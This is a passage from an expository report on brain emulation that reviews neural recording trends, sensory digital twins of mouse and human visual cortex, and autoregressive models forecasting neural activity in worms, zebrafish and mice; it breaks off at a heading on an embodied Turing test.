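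Nobody knows whether a model of a mouse needs a trillion tokens. One of the better models of how mouse visual neurons respond to films used about 900 minutes of recordings, but it predicts a much narrower range of things than an emulator would have to. A mouse does and knows less than the people who wrote the text on the internet, so it may take less data to model. But its recordings would be repetitive, since it would sleep through about half of them and spend much of the rest doing the same few things in the same arena.

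The two-year plan is also difficult because a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. Its brain would change throughout the experiment, so a model that treated the whole recording as coming from one fixed system would average the young animal with the old one.

### Extending the trend to a human brain

Mineault and colleagues forecast that imaging would reach about 10 million neurons in 2035. A human brain has 86 billion, which is 8,600 times as many, or about 13 more doublings. If the number kept doubling every 1.6 years, imaging would reach 86 billion neurons 21 years later, in about 2056.

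The date when recordings could cover a whole human brain depends heavily on the growth rate. The forecast rise from a million neurons in 2024 to 10 million in 2035 implies a doubling every 3.3 years, which is slower than the historical trend. At that rate, the date would be about 2078. Electrode recordings, starting from 5,000 neurons and doubling every 5.2 years, would take about 125 years.

Optical imaging can't continue any of these trends in a human head, because they come from recording ever wider areas near the surface of small brains. Even if surgeons could replace the entire skull with glass, and three-photon microscopes could image the outer 1.3 millimetres everywhere at once, the images would cover only about 70 cubic centimetres, or 6 per cent of the brain. This estimate treats the brain as a smooth ellipsoid of roughly 140 by 167 by 93 millimetres. Most of the cortex lies in folds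 below the imaged layer, as does most of the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain that contains about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons. The patient would also need genetic modification throughout the brain and would have to tolerate the heat from the lasers.

The trend line fails well before it reaches humans. It would pass the mouse's 70 million neurons in about 2040, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider imaging a whole mouse brain at cellular resolution physically infeasible with current or foreseeable optical methods. They think recording the whole mouse cortex is at least imaginable.

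Ultrasound travels much further through tissue than light does. Current probes can reportedly cover more than 30 per cent of a human brain, but they measure blood flow, at a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre and with a delay of around a second. Higher frequencies could in theory resolve single cells, but they would not travel as far. Another proposal, "neural dust", would scatter tiny implants through the brain and use ultrasound to power them and read their signals. Researchers have tested it in the nerves and muscles of rodents, but they still have no good way to deliver and read huge numbers of implants in a brain.

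Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually. According to the Allen Institute article, human brain emulation is a few decades away, but scientists would infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. That would require a detailed structural map, which the recording-driven route was supposed to avoid.

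### Stitching recordings together

The other way to get more coverage is to combine partial recordings, which researchers call stitching. In the simplest kind, a team images adjacent patches of cortex in one animal on different days, then joins the results. One group did this with a miniature microscope to cover more than 10,000 neurons in freely moving mice, about ten times as many as it could record at once.

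Some information is lost even here. Suppose neuron A is recorded on Monday and neuron B on Tuesday, and each fires on half of its trials. The recordings are equally consistent with the two neurons always firing together, never firing together, or firing independently. Showing the animal the same film on both days helps, because it reveals how each neuron responds to each scene. But it can't recover the part of their relationship that depends on internal states such as attention or a passing intention, because those differed between the two days. Recording some of the same neurons in both sessions helps to connect the two sessions.

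Stitching recordings across animals also requires a way to match corresponding parts. In the worm, researchers can match individual neurons, because nearly every worm has the same named cells and a colour-coding technique lets researchers identify them under the microscope. One modelling project pooled recordings from 284 worms. But up to 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so the same cell may play a somewhat different role in each.

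A mouse neuron has no exact counterpart in another mouse, so researchers can match mice by anatomy instead. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026) describes a model that aligns recordings from different mice using a common brain atlas, so that a given token represents the same area in each mouse. The method suits widefield imaging, which records the whole upper surface of the cortex at once but blurs neighbouring cells together. Alternatively, researchers can show many mice the same kinds of film and train a network with a shared core that processes the film and a separate readout for each animal's neurons.

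Pooling recordings across animals doesn't always help. Training a forecasting network on two other zebrafish before the target fish did not improve its predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that a single negative result on a new benchmark is weak evidence about what larger datasets might achieve.

Stitching recordings together looks impractical in people. If every implant recorded 1,000 different neurons, it would take 86 million volunteers to sample as many neurons as one brain contains, and the result would not be a recording of any one person's brain. A pooled model fills the gaps in one person's data with whatever is typical of the others. This is reasonable for things that people share, such as how the visual system responds to an edge, but it can't recover one person's memories if the electrodes missed the neurons that hold them.

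## Models that predict how neurons respond to sights and sounds

The most successful activity-trained models so far cover the early stages of vision and hearing, where pooling recordings works best. They predict how an animal's neurons will respond to what it sees or hears. Mineault and colleagues call such a model a sensory digital twin. An embodied digital twin would cover the whole animal, including its body, behaviour and surroundings.

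A sensory twin does only part of the job of Mitelut's *N1*, because it predicts neural activity almost entirely from the sensory input. It may also use a few measurements such as running speed, but it leaves out most of the brain's ongoing activity. Most twins model vision in mice or macaques, though others model hearing in rats and ferrets or the sense of limb position in macaques.

### From film to predicted response

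*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey et al., 2025) describes a model, or "digital twin", of the mouse visual cortex. The researchers fixed each mouse's head in place above a treadmill and showed it short films. A microscope recorded calcium signals from thousands of neurons six or seven times a second while a camera filmed the mouse's eye.

The film enters the model frame by frame. Because a mouse moves its eyes and its angle to the screen varies, the model first uses eye-tracking data to calculate which image reached the retina. A small separate network converts running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the mouse is, into a signal that can adjust later processing.

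The next part of the model is the core, a large neural network that all the modelled neurons share. Its first layers pick out patterns in short stretches of film, and its later layers carry information forward from frame to frame. At each moment the core produces 512 numbers for every position in the image, each measuring how strongly a particular visual feature is present there. The core learns these features in training.

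Finally, each neuron has its own readout, which consists of a position in the image and a weight for each of the 512 features:

*r* = exp( *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*h*₅₁₂ + *b* )

Here *r* is the neuron's predicted response, the *h* values are the core's features at that neuron's position, the *w* values are the neuron's weights, and *b* is a constant. The exponential keeps the prediction above zero, since a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. A neuron that prefers upright edges would have large weights on the features that detect them.

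Training compares each prediction *r* with the recorded response *y* and adjusts the whole network to reduce

*r* − *y* log *r*

summed over all neurons and moments. For any given *y*, this quantity is smallest when *r* equals *y*. It is called the Poisson loss, and it treats spikes as random events whose average rate the model has to guess. As a result, an error of two spikes costs more for a neuron that rarely fires than for a busy one. Some twins minimise the squared error instead, which penalises both errors equally. Wang and colleagues tried both and found that the Poisson loss gave predictions 9.6 per cent more accurate.

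Training adjusts the core and the readouts together, so the core learns whatever helps predict many neurons at once, and each readout has to learn only what sets its neuron apart. This matters for emulation because it separates what a group of animals has in common from what is particular to one of them.

### Explainable variance explained

If a mouse sees the same film ten times, a neuron will respond a little differently each time. A model that knows only the film can't predict those differences, so counting them as errors would make even a perfect model look poor. Explainable variance explained corrects for this:

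FEVE = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) measures how well a model predicts a neuron's response after correcting for noise. Noise is the variation in the response between showings of the same film, which researchers estimate by repeating the film. Suppose a neuron's response has a total variance of 10, of which 6 is noise. A perfect model would still have a mean squared error of 6, so there are 4 units of variance to explain. A model with an error of 7 leaves 1 of those 4 units unexplained, so its FEVE is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Without the correction, it would seem to explain only 30 per cent of the variance.

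Many researchers report a normalised correlation instead. Wang and colleagues average a neuron's responses over the repeats, correlate the average with the model's prediction, and divide by the highest correlation the remaining noise allows. Squaring the result gives a rough estimate of FEVE, and Mineault and colleagues used this conversion to compare studies that reported different measures. A normalised correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42 per cent of the explainable variance.

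### How accuracy grows with recording time

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and neuroscientists have studied it for more than seventy years. Even so, two of them, Olshausen and Field, once estimated that the field still didn't know what 85 per cent of it was doing. To see how far twins might close this gap, Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of visual areas and plotted accuracy against recording time. In each area, the points followed the same kind of curve:

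FEVE = σ( *a* log *t* + *c* )

where *t* is the recording time, *a* sets how steeply accuracy rises, *c* shifts the curve left or right, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1:

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Because accuracy depends on the logarithm of time, each further gain requires multiplying the recording time, not just adding a fixed number of hours.

From these curves, Mineault and colleagues projected that explaining 80 per cent of the explainable variance would take about 3 hours of recording for V1 in macaques, 8 hours for V1 in mice, and 26 hours for V4 in macaques, an area further along the visual pathway where neurons respond to more complex features. A single session with Neuropixels probes lasts at most three or four hours, so only the macaque V1 recording would fit into one. For V4, researchers would need electrodes that stay in the brain, or imaging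 that finds the same neurons again on different days.

These are best-case figures. Nearly all the studies used still photographs and tested the models on the same kinds of images used in training. The studies also processed their data in different ways.

**The readout and the core.** These projections apply to individual neurons, so they mostly reflect how long it takes to fit a readout. If the core already computes the right features, fitting a readout amounts to estimating *M* weights from *N* noisy observations. For the simplest version of this problem, Mineault and colleagues derive

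FEVE ≈ *N* / ( *N* + *M* × noise )

where the noise is measured relative to the signal. With 100 weights and noise four times as strong as the signal, it takes 1,600 observations to reach 0.8 and 3,600 to reach 0.9.

If the core computes the wrong features, no amount of data for weighting them will make up for it, so the quality of the core sets a ceiling on accuracy. For example, some V1 neurons respond to an edge anywhere within a small region, which no weighted sum of pixel brightnesses can reproduce. Mineault and colleagues describe how this ceiling rises with data using another sigmoid, this time in the logarithm of recording time multiplied by the number of neurons.

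They fitted both curves to results from a 2021 study of mouse V1 by Lurz and colleagues. The slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. Interpreting these slopes requires the base of the logarithm, which the main text doesn't give. The appendix shows that the logarithm is natural, because the formula above equals a sigmoid of the logarithm only in that case.

The extra data needed to go from 0.8 to 0.9 then follows from the slopes. The sigmoid equals 0.8 when its input is ln 4 and 0.9 when its input is ln 9, a difference of 0.81. The data must therefore grow by a factor of

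- e^(0.81 / 1.13) ≈ 2 for the readout
- e^(0.81 / 0.15) ≈ 223 for the core.

Doubling a recording session is often possible, but raising the core's ceiling from 0.8 to 0.9 would take 223 times as many neuron-hours, for example 20 times as many neurons recorded for 11 times as long. (If the logarithm were base 10, the factors would be about 5 and 250,000 instead of 2 and 223.) The 0.15 comes from a single study, and applying it to a 223-fold increase is a long extrapolation. A better network or more varied images might also speed up learning. The core can learn from many animals, so no single mouse has to provide all the data.

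### Transfer to new mice and new stimuli

Wang and colleagues tested how much a shared core helps. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice and trained the core on eight of them, which provided about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of film responses. Then they froze the core and fitted only the rest of the model to new mice. For comparison, they trained a complete model from scratch on each new mouse.

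The models trained from scratch needed over an hour of recordings to exceed a median normalised correlation of 0.65 in every new mouse, while those with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes. Most of what a model has to learn about a mouse's visual cortex seems to be common to other mice.

The second test used stimuli unlike anything in the training films: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. With only 16 minutes of film responses from a new mouse, a model using the shared core predicted the mouse's responses to the striped patches with a median normalised correlation above 0.55. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour to do as well. No part of either model had trained on striped patches. This is the best evidence that the core learned something about how the visual cortex processes images, beyond the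 regularities of natural films.

Researchers can also run experiments on the model in place of the animal. Wang and colleagues measured the edge angle that each of about 30,000 neurons responded to most strongly, both in three mice and in the models of those mice. The median difference between mouse and model was 4 degrees for the 11 per cent of neurons most selective for angle, and 7 degrees under a looser threshold that included 43 per cent. The remaining neurons were less selective, so the comparison is less informative for them. In a related technique called an inception loop, researchers use a model to design the image that should excite a neuron most, then show that image to the animal to see whether it does.

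### Cell types and wiring

The shared core was especially useful for a mouse in the MICrONS project. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of the mouse's visual cortex, then sliced up the tissue to map its wiring. Because they had little time with the living animal, the 14 recording sessions gave an average of only 42 minutes of training data each. The median normalised correlation was between 0.58 and 0.76 with the shared core, and between 0.48 and 0.65 without it.

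Researchers could use the twin to keep testing the mouse's neurons after the tissue was gone. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used the twin to measure visual properties of MICrONS neurons that the original experiment hadn't tested, then related those properties to the mapped anatomy.

The readout weights contained some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues treated each neuron's 512 weights as a "functional barcode" and trained a simple classifier to predict the neuron's location and cell type. The classifier identified the right visual area 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. For 11 cell types defined by their shape, it was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

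Cell types lie at different depths, and calcium imaging becomes noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been relying on image quality. Wang and colleagues found that the barcodes still improved predictions when they also gave the classifier the cells' depth.

Their evidence on wiring comes from companion studies. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to films were more likely to be connected, both within and between brain areas. According to Wang and colleagues, the barcodes also predicted connections better than the distance between cells alone.

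So a model trained on activity can recover some information about structure that wasn't in its training data, but far less than a connectome. The cell-type classifier was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and it had to be trained on anatomical labels. Knowing that similar neurons tend to connect also doesn't reveal which of the many similar pairs do.

### More data or larger models

More recordings could improve sensory twins, and so could larger networks trained on the same recordings. Language models improved with increases in both data and network size. In mice, the evidence so far suggests that more recordings help more than larger networks.

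*OmniMouse* is the largest test, with 2.3 million neurons recorded from the visual cortex of 73 mice over 323 sessions. During training, the researchers hid different parts of each recording and had the network predict them from the rest, which might be the film, other neurons' activity, earlier activity, or the mouse's running and eye movements. The same network could therefore predict responses to a film, infer behaviour from neural activity, or forecast the next second of activity. The researchers varied the number of parameters from 1 million to 300 million and the number of training sessions from 8 to 323.

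Given the film and the activity of 256 other neurons, a version of the model with 5 million parameters had a single-trial correlation of 0.27 after training on 8 sessions and 0.35 after training on all 323. With all 323 sessions, increasing the model to 300 million parameters raised the correlation only to 0.37, and predictions of neural activity hardly improved beyond 80 million parameters. These scores are lower than Wang's partly because *OmniMouse* compares predictions with individual trials and doesn't correct for noise.

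Extra data also helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. But even the gains from data were modest. By Mineault's fitted slope, forty times as much data would raise a core's ceiling from 0.8 to only about 0.87. The researchers suspect that their films weren't varied enough. By analogy with language models, where scaling produced sudden new abilities, they also suggest that richer datasets might do the same here, but the curves in their own results have been smooth so far.

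Better design has helped too. Wang and colleagues' network was 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than an earlier model when trained on the same data, although they credit most of their model's performance to its larger dataset.

The largest human models predict fMRI brain scans instead of the activity of single neurons. In 2025, a team at Meta won the Algonauts competition for predicting brain responses to films, ahead of more than 260 other teams. They trained their model, *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), on scans of four people who had each watched more than 80 hours of television and films, mostly the sitcom *Friends*. The model passes the script, sound and pictures through three existing AI models. A transformer then combines their outputs and predicts the signal in 1,000 regions of the cortex, with a separate final layer for each person.

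TRIBE therefore starts with a great deal of knowledge that didn't come from brains, such as the word meanings its language model had already learned. The transformer still had to learn how that knowledge relates to brain activity, and removing the transformer reduced the average correlation from 0.31 to 0.23. Using all three AI models also worked better than using any one alone, especially in brain regions that combine the senses.

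The researchers report a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describe it as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is closer to the square of the correlation, about 30 per cent. The raw correlation fell from 0.32 for a season of *Friends* that the model hadn't seen to an average of 0.21 for films of other kinds, and was 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

Its successor, TRIBE v2, used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can predict responses in people who weren't in the training data and reproduces a range of results from classic experiments on vision and language. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it predicts activity at 70,000 points, up from 1,000 in the earlier model.

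Accuracy rose steadily with more recordings in both versions, with no sign of levelling off. The second version changed the data, the resolution and the model together, so comparing the two versions can't show how much each change contributed. Model size may matter more for human scans than for mouse neurons. *OmniMouse* cites a 2023 study by Antonello and colleagues in which predictions of fMRI responses to language and sound kept improving as the AI models got larger.

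Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts blood oxygen levels in the brain and, by default, the response of an average person, so *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) is generous in calling it "a digital twin of human neural activity". *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) used the model in this default mode to generate artificial scans. The model had never trained on still images, so the researchers had to turn each picture into a static three-second video.

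*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (2026), an outside test of the model, combined the predicted activity across the whole cortex into one number per second, as a possible measure of how engaging a video was. That number didn't predict which parts of YouTube videos viewers replayed. TRIBE might still predict brain activity well, because the total strength of a response may be a poor measure of interest. But the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives or preferences directly from predicted scans.

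To predict how single neurons respond in people, Mineault and colleagues suggest training a model's core on macaque data and then adapting it with human fMRI scans. They think the auditory cortex might allow a more direct approach, since research on speech implants should produce more recordings there. Both ideas are extrapolations, because macaque and human visual systems differ, and many different models often fit fMRI data equally well.

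### Averaged, passive and unable to learn

Explainable variance leaves out much of what an emulation would need. Suppose someone watches the same film twice and finds it frightening the first time and dull the second. A neuron that tracked the fear would respond differently each time, and the formula would count part of the difference as noise. A twin could therefore score a perfect 1 while missing the effects of memory, mood and attention. Single-trial scores include those effects but don't separate them from randomness.

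The core, like any model trained on data pooled across animals, describes an average animal. Mineault and colleagues hope that a good core will capture a typical sensory system and transfer to other neurons, other animals and perhaps other species. In Wang's model, the part specific to each mouse is mainly a position and 512 weights for each recorded neuron. These describe what the neuron responds to in an image, but they don't capture the mouse's memories or desires.

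The head-fixed animals did very little during these recordings, and their movements had no effect on the films, whereas an animal normally changes what it sees by moving. Removing running speed and pupil size from Wang's model reduced its accuracy by only 2.8 per cent. Behaviour might matter more in a mouse that was hunting or escaping, and averaging over repeats would also hide some of its influence. *OmniMouse* describes a model that learned to infer running and eye movements from neural activity, but says it is unclear whether the approach would work for more complex behaviour.

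None of these twins learns from experience after training. Wang's model was trained on 2.33-second clips, and its recurrent layers can carry information from one frame to the next, but its weights stay fixed however often it sees a film. If a real mouse learned that a certain pattern meant food, its neurons might begin to respond differently, but the twin's responses would not change. Mineault and colleagues describe such models as static snapshots assembled from several animals. They expect models that learn, or that copy one individual, to need more data, but find it hard to predict how much.

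## Models that predict the next moment of activity and behaviour

A sensory twin predicts neural responses to a stimulus such as a film, so it has nothing to predict once the film ends. A brain stays active even in the dark, because each moment of its activity depends partly on the moment before. An emulation would have to generate activity in the same way, so it would need a working version of *N1*, the function in Mitelut's scheme that turns one state of the brain into the next.

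Autoregressive models are the obvious candidates for emulation because they can run on their own predictions. Many researchers who build them have nearer goals. For example, a brain implant that controls a cursor works better if its software predicts activity 50 to 100 milliseconds ahead, which makes up for delays in reading and processing the signal.

### Turning recordings into tokens

Text already comes in words, but neural recordings come as lists of spike times or fluctuating fluorescence traces, so the researcher has to decide what counts as one unit of input.

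Models usually handle spikes by counting them. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divides time into 50-millisecond bins and counts how often each neuron fired in each bin. A session with 700 neurons becomes 20 lists per second, each containing 700 small whole numbers, most of them zero. The networks take the last ten lists, which cover half a second, and output the expected count for every neuron in the next bin. POYO (Azabou and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every spike as a token, labelled with the neuron that fired and the time, so it keeps the exact timing and needs no tokens for silent neurons.

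Fluorescence changes slowly, so using a separate token for every neuron in every frame would produce many nearly identical tokens. *POCO* (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cuts each neuron's trace into pieces of 16 frames, so 48 frames of history become three tokens per neuron instead of 48.

Every session also records different neurons, so the model needs a way to match them. For worms, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues gave their networks 302 slots, one for each named neuron, and a mask that marks which slots a recording fills (*Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, 2024). Duan and colleagues, who also worked with fish and mice, followed POYO in giving every recorded neuron its own set of learned numbers, called a unit embedding. Each session also gets an embedding, which accounts for differences in frame rate or brightness. Training adjusts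 the embeddings along with the rest of the network, so neurons that behave alike tend to end up with similar embeddings, whichever animal they came from. The embeddings clustered by brain region even though the model had no anatomical labels, and a trained model adapted to a new recording with little extra training.

The model has to store nearly all its information about an individual animal in a short list of numbers per neuron, as a sensory twin does in its readouts.

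The forecast itself has two parts. A small network predicts each neuron's next 16 frames from that neuron's own past. A second network reads the tokens from all the neurons, compresses them into eight summary vectors, and uses the summary to adjust the first network:

forecast = *W*₂ [ ReLU( *W*₁*x* + *b*₁ ) × *γ* + *β* ] + *b*₂

Here *x* is the neuron's recent activity, the *W*s and *b*s are learned weights and constants that all neurons share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers *γ* and offsets *β* come from the second network and differ for each neuron and moment. The rest of the brain can therefore affect a neuron only by changing how the model processes that neuron's own history, and the influence of thousands of neurons has to pass through the eight vectors. This design is sensible for forecasting, but it does not resemble a set of connections between individual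 cells.

### Why rollouts drift

A model that learns to predict one step ahead always sees the true past during training. In a rollout it sees its own guesses. Suppose the model makes an error of size *ε* at every step, and the system it models multiplies any existing discrepancy by a factor *L* from one step to the next. After *k* steps the total error is roughly

*ε* × ( *L*^*k* − 1 ) / ( *L* − 1 )

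If *L* is 0.9, the system forgets disturbances, and the error after 32 steps is about 10 times *ε*. If *L* is 1.1, the error is about 200 times *ε*, even though the one-step accuracy is the same. Mineault and colleagues describe brains as operating at the edge of chaos, which means *L* is close to 1 and modest differences in the dynamics could matter a great deal.

Real rollouts can be worse than this formula suggests, because *ε* doesn't stay constant. Once the predicted activity no longer resembles anything in the recordings, the model is working from a state it wasn't trained on, and its next prediction is likely to be less accurate. A model that minimises squared error also tends to predict averages, as the weather models do, and when those averages are fed back in as input, the activity tends to flatten out.

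Forecasters often avoid the problem by predicting all the steps at once. Duan and colleagues' model outputs 16 frames together, so none of them depends on the model's own earlier predictions. This usually gives better scores, but it doesn't test whether a model can run by itself. To go beyond the sixteenth frame, the model would have to use its own predictions as input.

Duan and colleagues also tested a plain autoregressive transformer as a baseline. They scored each model as 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from repeating the last observed frame, so a score of 0 means the model is no better than repetition. The transformer scored 0.31 on recordings from mice, but −0.05 and −0.88 on two sets of zebrafish recordings and −0.32 and −1.02 on two sets from worms. In the last case, its error was about twice that of repetition. A more carefully designed autoregressive model might do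 much better.

Forecasts of human brain scans show a similar pattern. *Probabilistic Prediction of Neural Dynamics via Autoregressive Flow Matching* (2026) compares a model that predicts fMRI signals step by step with a version that lacks this structure. The step-by-step model learned faster and was more accurate at short range, but its accuracy fell more steeply at longer horizons, as one would expect if errors accumulate. *BrainVista* (2026) reports the best results so far on three fMRI datasets for forecasts 20 steps ahead, but its model also receives the film the person is watching, which helps keep the forecasts accurate.

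### Worms

The worm should be the easiest animal to model this way. Simeon and colleagues pooled eight public datasets covering 284 worms, which were variously crawling, held still, asleep or stimulated with light. The average number of neurons identified per worm ranged from 34 to 110 across the datasets, and 55 of the worm's 302 neurons never appeared in any of them. The researchers converted all the recordings to one frame every two-thirds of a second, trained networks on the first half of each recording to predict the next frame, and tested them on the second half.

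More data helped in a regular way. On logarithmic axes the error fell along a straight line, with a slope of −0.65 for the best type of network (a recurrent one, which carries a memory from frame to frame) and −0.40 for the worst (which sees only the current frame). A slope of −0.65 means that the error is proportional to

(amount of data)^(−0.65)

so doubling the data divides the error by 2^0.65, or about 1.57, the figure that Zanichelli and colleagues quote in their survey. The slopes were similar in datasets from different laboratories, which is a good reason to pool them.

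The absolute results are less impressive. Repeating the current frame gave an error of 0.0354, and a simple linear model managed 0.0353. Even with all 284 worms, only the recurrent networks beat repetition, and the transformer did not. For most of the networks, more data only brought the error closer to what repetition achieves without any training. Repetition was hard to beat partly because the researchers smoothed each trace so that every frame was half made up of the smoothed frame before it. As a check, they also tested the networks on artificial data from a random walk, where repetition is provably the best strategy, and no network beat it.

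Simeon and colleagues then gave each trained network two minutes of real activity and had it generate the next two minutes, one frame at a time. They concluded that their results "fall short of producing long-horizon predictive and generative models" of the worm's nervous system. The networks also had no information about what the worm sensed or did.

Duan and colleagues' results in worms raise another doubt, because information about other neurons has added little so far, even in an animal whose neurons all have names. On recordings from 40 worms, their full model scored 0.21, while the part that uses only each neuron's own past scored 0.27 by itself. In a smaller set of five worms, the full model was slightly ahead, at 0.36 against 0.35. The recordings covered only about 130 cells each, so missing neurons may explain why the full model did not do better.

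### Zebrafish

ZAPBench, the recording of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, is the fairest test of how well current methods predict the activity of a whole vertebrate brain. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) fixed the fish's head in place, left its tail free, and showed it nine kinds of visual stimulus, such as flashes, moving dots and rotating patterns. A forecasting model receives either 4 frames of activity (a few seconds) or 256 frames (about four minutes) and must predict every neuron's activity for the next 32 frames (about half a minute). One of the nine conditions is left out of the training data entirely.

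Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average activity, and the other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

Most models beat the first baseline, but the second was harder to beat. With the short history, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it at 32 frames ahead, even though a model could also use information about the stimulus. With the long history, the models beat both baselines and performed similarly to one another. A very simple network that predicts each neuron's activity from its own past did about as well as the more elaborate ones.

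That last result matters more for emulation than the ranking does, because a model in which no neuron affects any other can't be a copy of a brain, however good its forecasts are. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the other models aren't making full use of information across neurons. The exception was a network that works directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. It was the best model with the short history, and its lead was largest one frame ahead. In the condition held out from training, it led only on the first frame. Another model did badly there because it relied on descriptions of the stimuli it was trained on.

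The errors also clustered in certain regions, especially the pallium, which probably has a role in learning and memory. Nobody knows how much better a forecast could be, because some of the activity is random and some depends on things the microscope can't see, such as smells or the brain's chemical state. A connectome of the same fish may help to answer this. Researchers have sliced its brain and imaged it with an electron microscope, and once specialists have corrected the automatic tracing, ZAPBench will be the first whole-brain recording of a vertebrate with a matching connectome.

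Duan and colleagues tested their model on two other sets of zebrafish. In one set, training a single model on all 19 fish raised the score from 0.47 to 0.53, whereas ZAPBench's video network had not improved when trained on two extra fish. But the scores of 0.47 and 0.53 are for 512 broad patterns that summarise the whole brain. For individual neurons in the same fish, the full model scored 0.25, the same as the part of it that uses no information from the rest of the brain.

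Training on unrelated data doesn't seem to replace training on neural activity. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) includes two large models that had learned to forecast from many other kinds of time series. Both did poorly on activity from the mouse cortex at first. After both had further training on neural data, one became competitive.

### Spikes in monkeys and mice

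The best-known large models of spiking activity can't predict future activity. Azabou and colleagues trained POYO to infer an animal's movements from its spikes, using over 100 hours of recordings from more than 27,000 neurons in seven monkeys. The Neural Data Transformer (NDT) family, which Ye and Pandarinath began in 2021, learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a recording from the activity before and after them. Both families are useful for brain implants, and both show that a single network can learn from many sessions. But filling a gap in a recording is much easier than continuing the recording from past activity alone, and a model that needs future activity as input can't generate it. Minnick and colleagues left POYO and NDT out of their comparison because either would have needed substantial rebuilding to forecast.

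They trained seven other types of network instead and compared them on 39 of their 105 recording sessions from mice performing visual decision tasks. The full collection covers about 89,800 neurons. Each network predicted spike counts in the next 50-millisecond bin from past spikes alone. The best five were nearly tied, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.50 between predicted and actual counts (1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship). Repeating the previous bin's counts scored about 0, although the same method is hard to beat on calcium signals, which change slowly.

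The figure of 0.50 gives extra weight to neurons whose firing varies a lot. In Minnick and colleagues' breakdown, the best network tracked the population's total activity well, with a correlation of 0.76, but was worse at predicting which neurons would fire (0.55). For individual neurons, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 in the motor cortex to 0.08 in a group of mostly limbic areas, with the hippocampus at 0.13. Neurons that fire very regularly were among the hardest to predict, perhaps because their rhythm comes from inside the cell. Minnick and colleagues suspect that the hippocampus is hard to predict because its activity depends on events more than half a second earlier.

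Training on all 105 sessions raised the main correlation to 0.56, but the added sessions also recorded more neurons at once, so it is unclear which change helped. A high correlation can be misleading if it is measured on training data. One of the study's simpler models, a linear model with about 7,000 weights per neuron, had a correlation of 1.000 on its training data but −0.015 on the later part of the session.

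These networks weren't given information about what the mouse saw or did, so they could hardly have predicted a flash on the screen. The results therefore don't show how accurate such predictions could be. But the networks used half a second of context to forecast a twentieth of a second, which is very far from what an emulation needs. Minnick and colleagues didn't test rollouts.

### A body and a world

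Even a much better forecaster would be limited by its recorded data, because an animal's actions change what it senses next and a recording contains only the sensations that followed from the real animal's actions. In one ZAPBench condition, a striped pattern drifted beneath the fish, which swam as if against a current. The equipment measured the electrical signals in its tail and adjusted the speed of the stripes to match. If a model of this fish swims a little harder than the real one did, the stripes should move differently, but the recorded stripes move as they did for the real fish, so from then on the model is reacting to the consequences of the real fish's behaviour instead of its own.

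The model needs a body that turns its output into movement, and a world that turns movement into new sensations. Mineault and colleagues call the model, body and world together an embodied digital twin. Its state can include neural activity, chemical state, limb positions and the connectome. Nobody can measure all of these at once, so Mineault and colleagues suggest giving the model measurements from several past moments instead of one, because a history of partial measurements can sometimes make up for unmeasured variables.

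The proposed system combines parts that mostly exist. A sensory twin would supply the input, an autoregressive model trained on neural activity and behaviour would act as the controller, and a physics simulator would supply the body. Researchers already have simulated bodies of varying quality for worms, flies, zebrafish, mice, rats, macaques and people. Senses are harder to simulate. A virtual camera can stand in for eyes, but rodents depend heavily on their whiskers and on smell, and nobody has a good way to simulate either in an animal that moves freely.

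*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that generates a worm's changing shape from a neural recording it hasn't seen, and also predicts neural activity from the shape. By eye, the generated postures are indistinguishable from real ones. Because each experiment captured only some of the neurons, the researchers assumed that neurons are independent of one another once the behaviour is known. The model therefore captures how activity and movement are related, but not how one neuron drives the next.

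Mineault and colleagues expect gaps in the model, because recordings rarely include the unusual situations that matter most and no simulated world matches the real one. They propose to continue the training inside the simulator with imitation learning or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for succeeding at a task. They compare this to the way companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot. The extra training would probably make the virtual animal more robust, but it would also make the animal less of a copy, because the researchers' choice of reward would decide what it did in situations that nobody recorded. Reinforcement learning can contribute a great deal by itself. For example, one group used it to connect a worm's wiring diagram to the legs of a simulated fly.

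### The embodied Turing test

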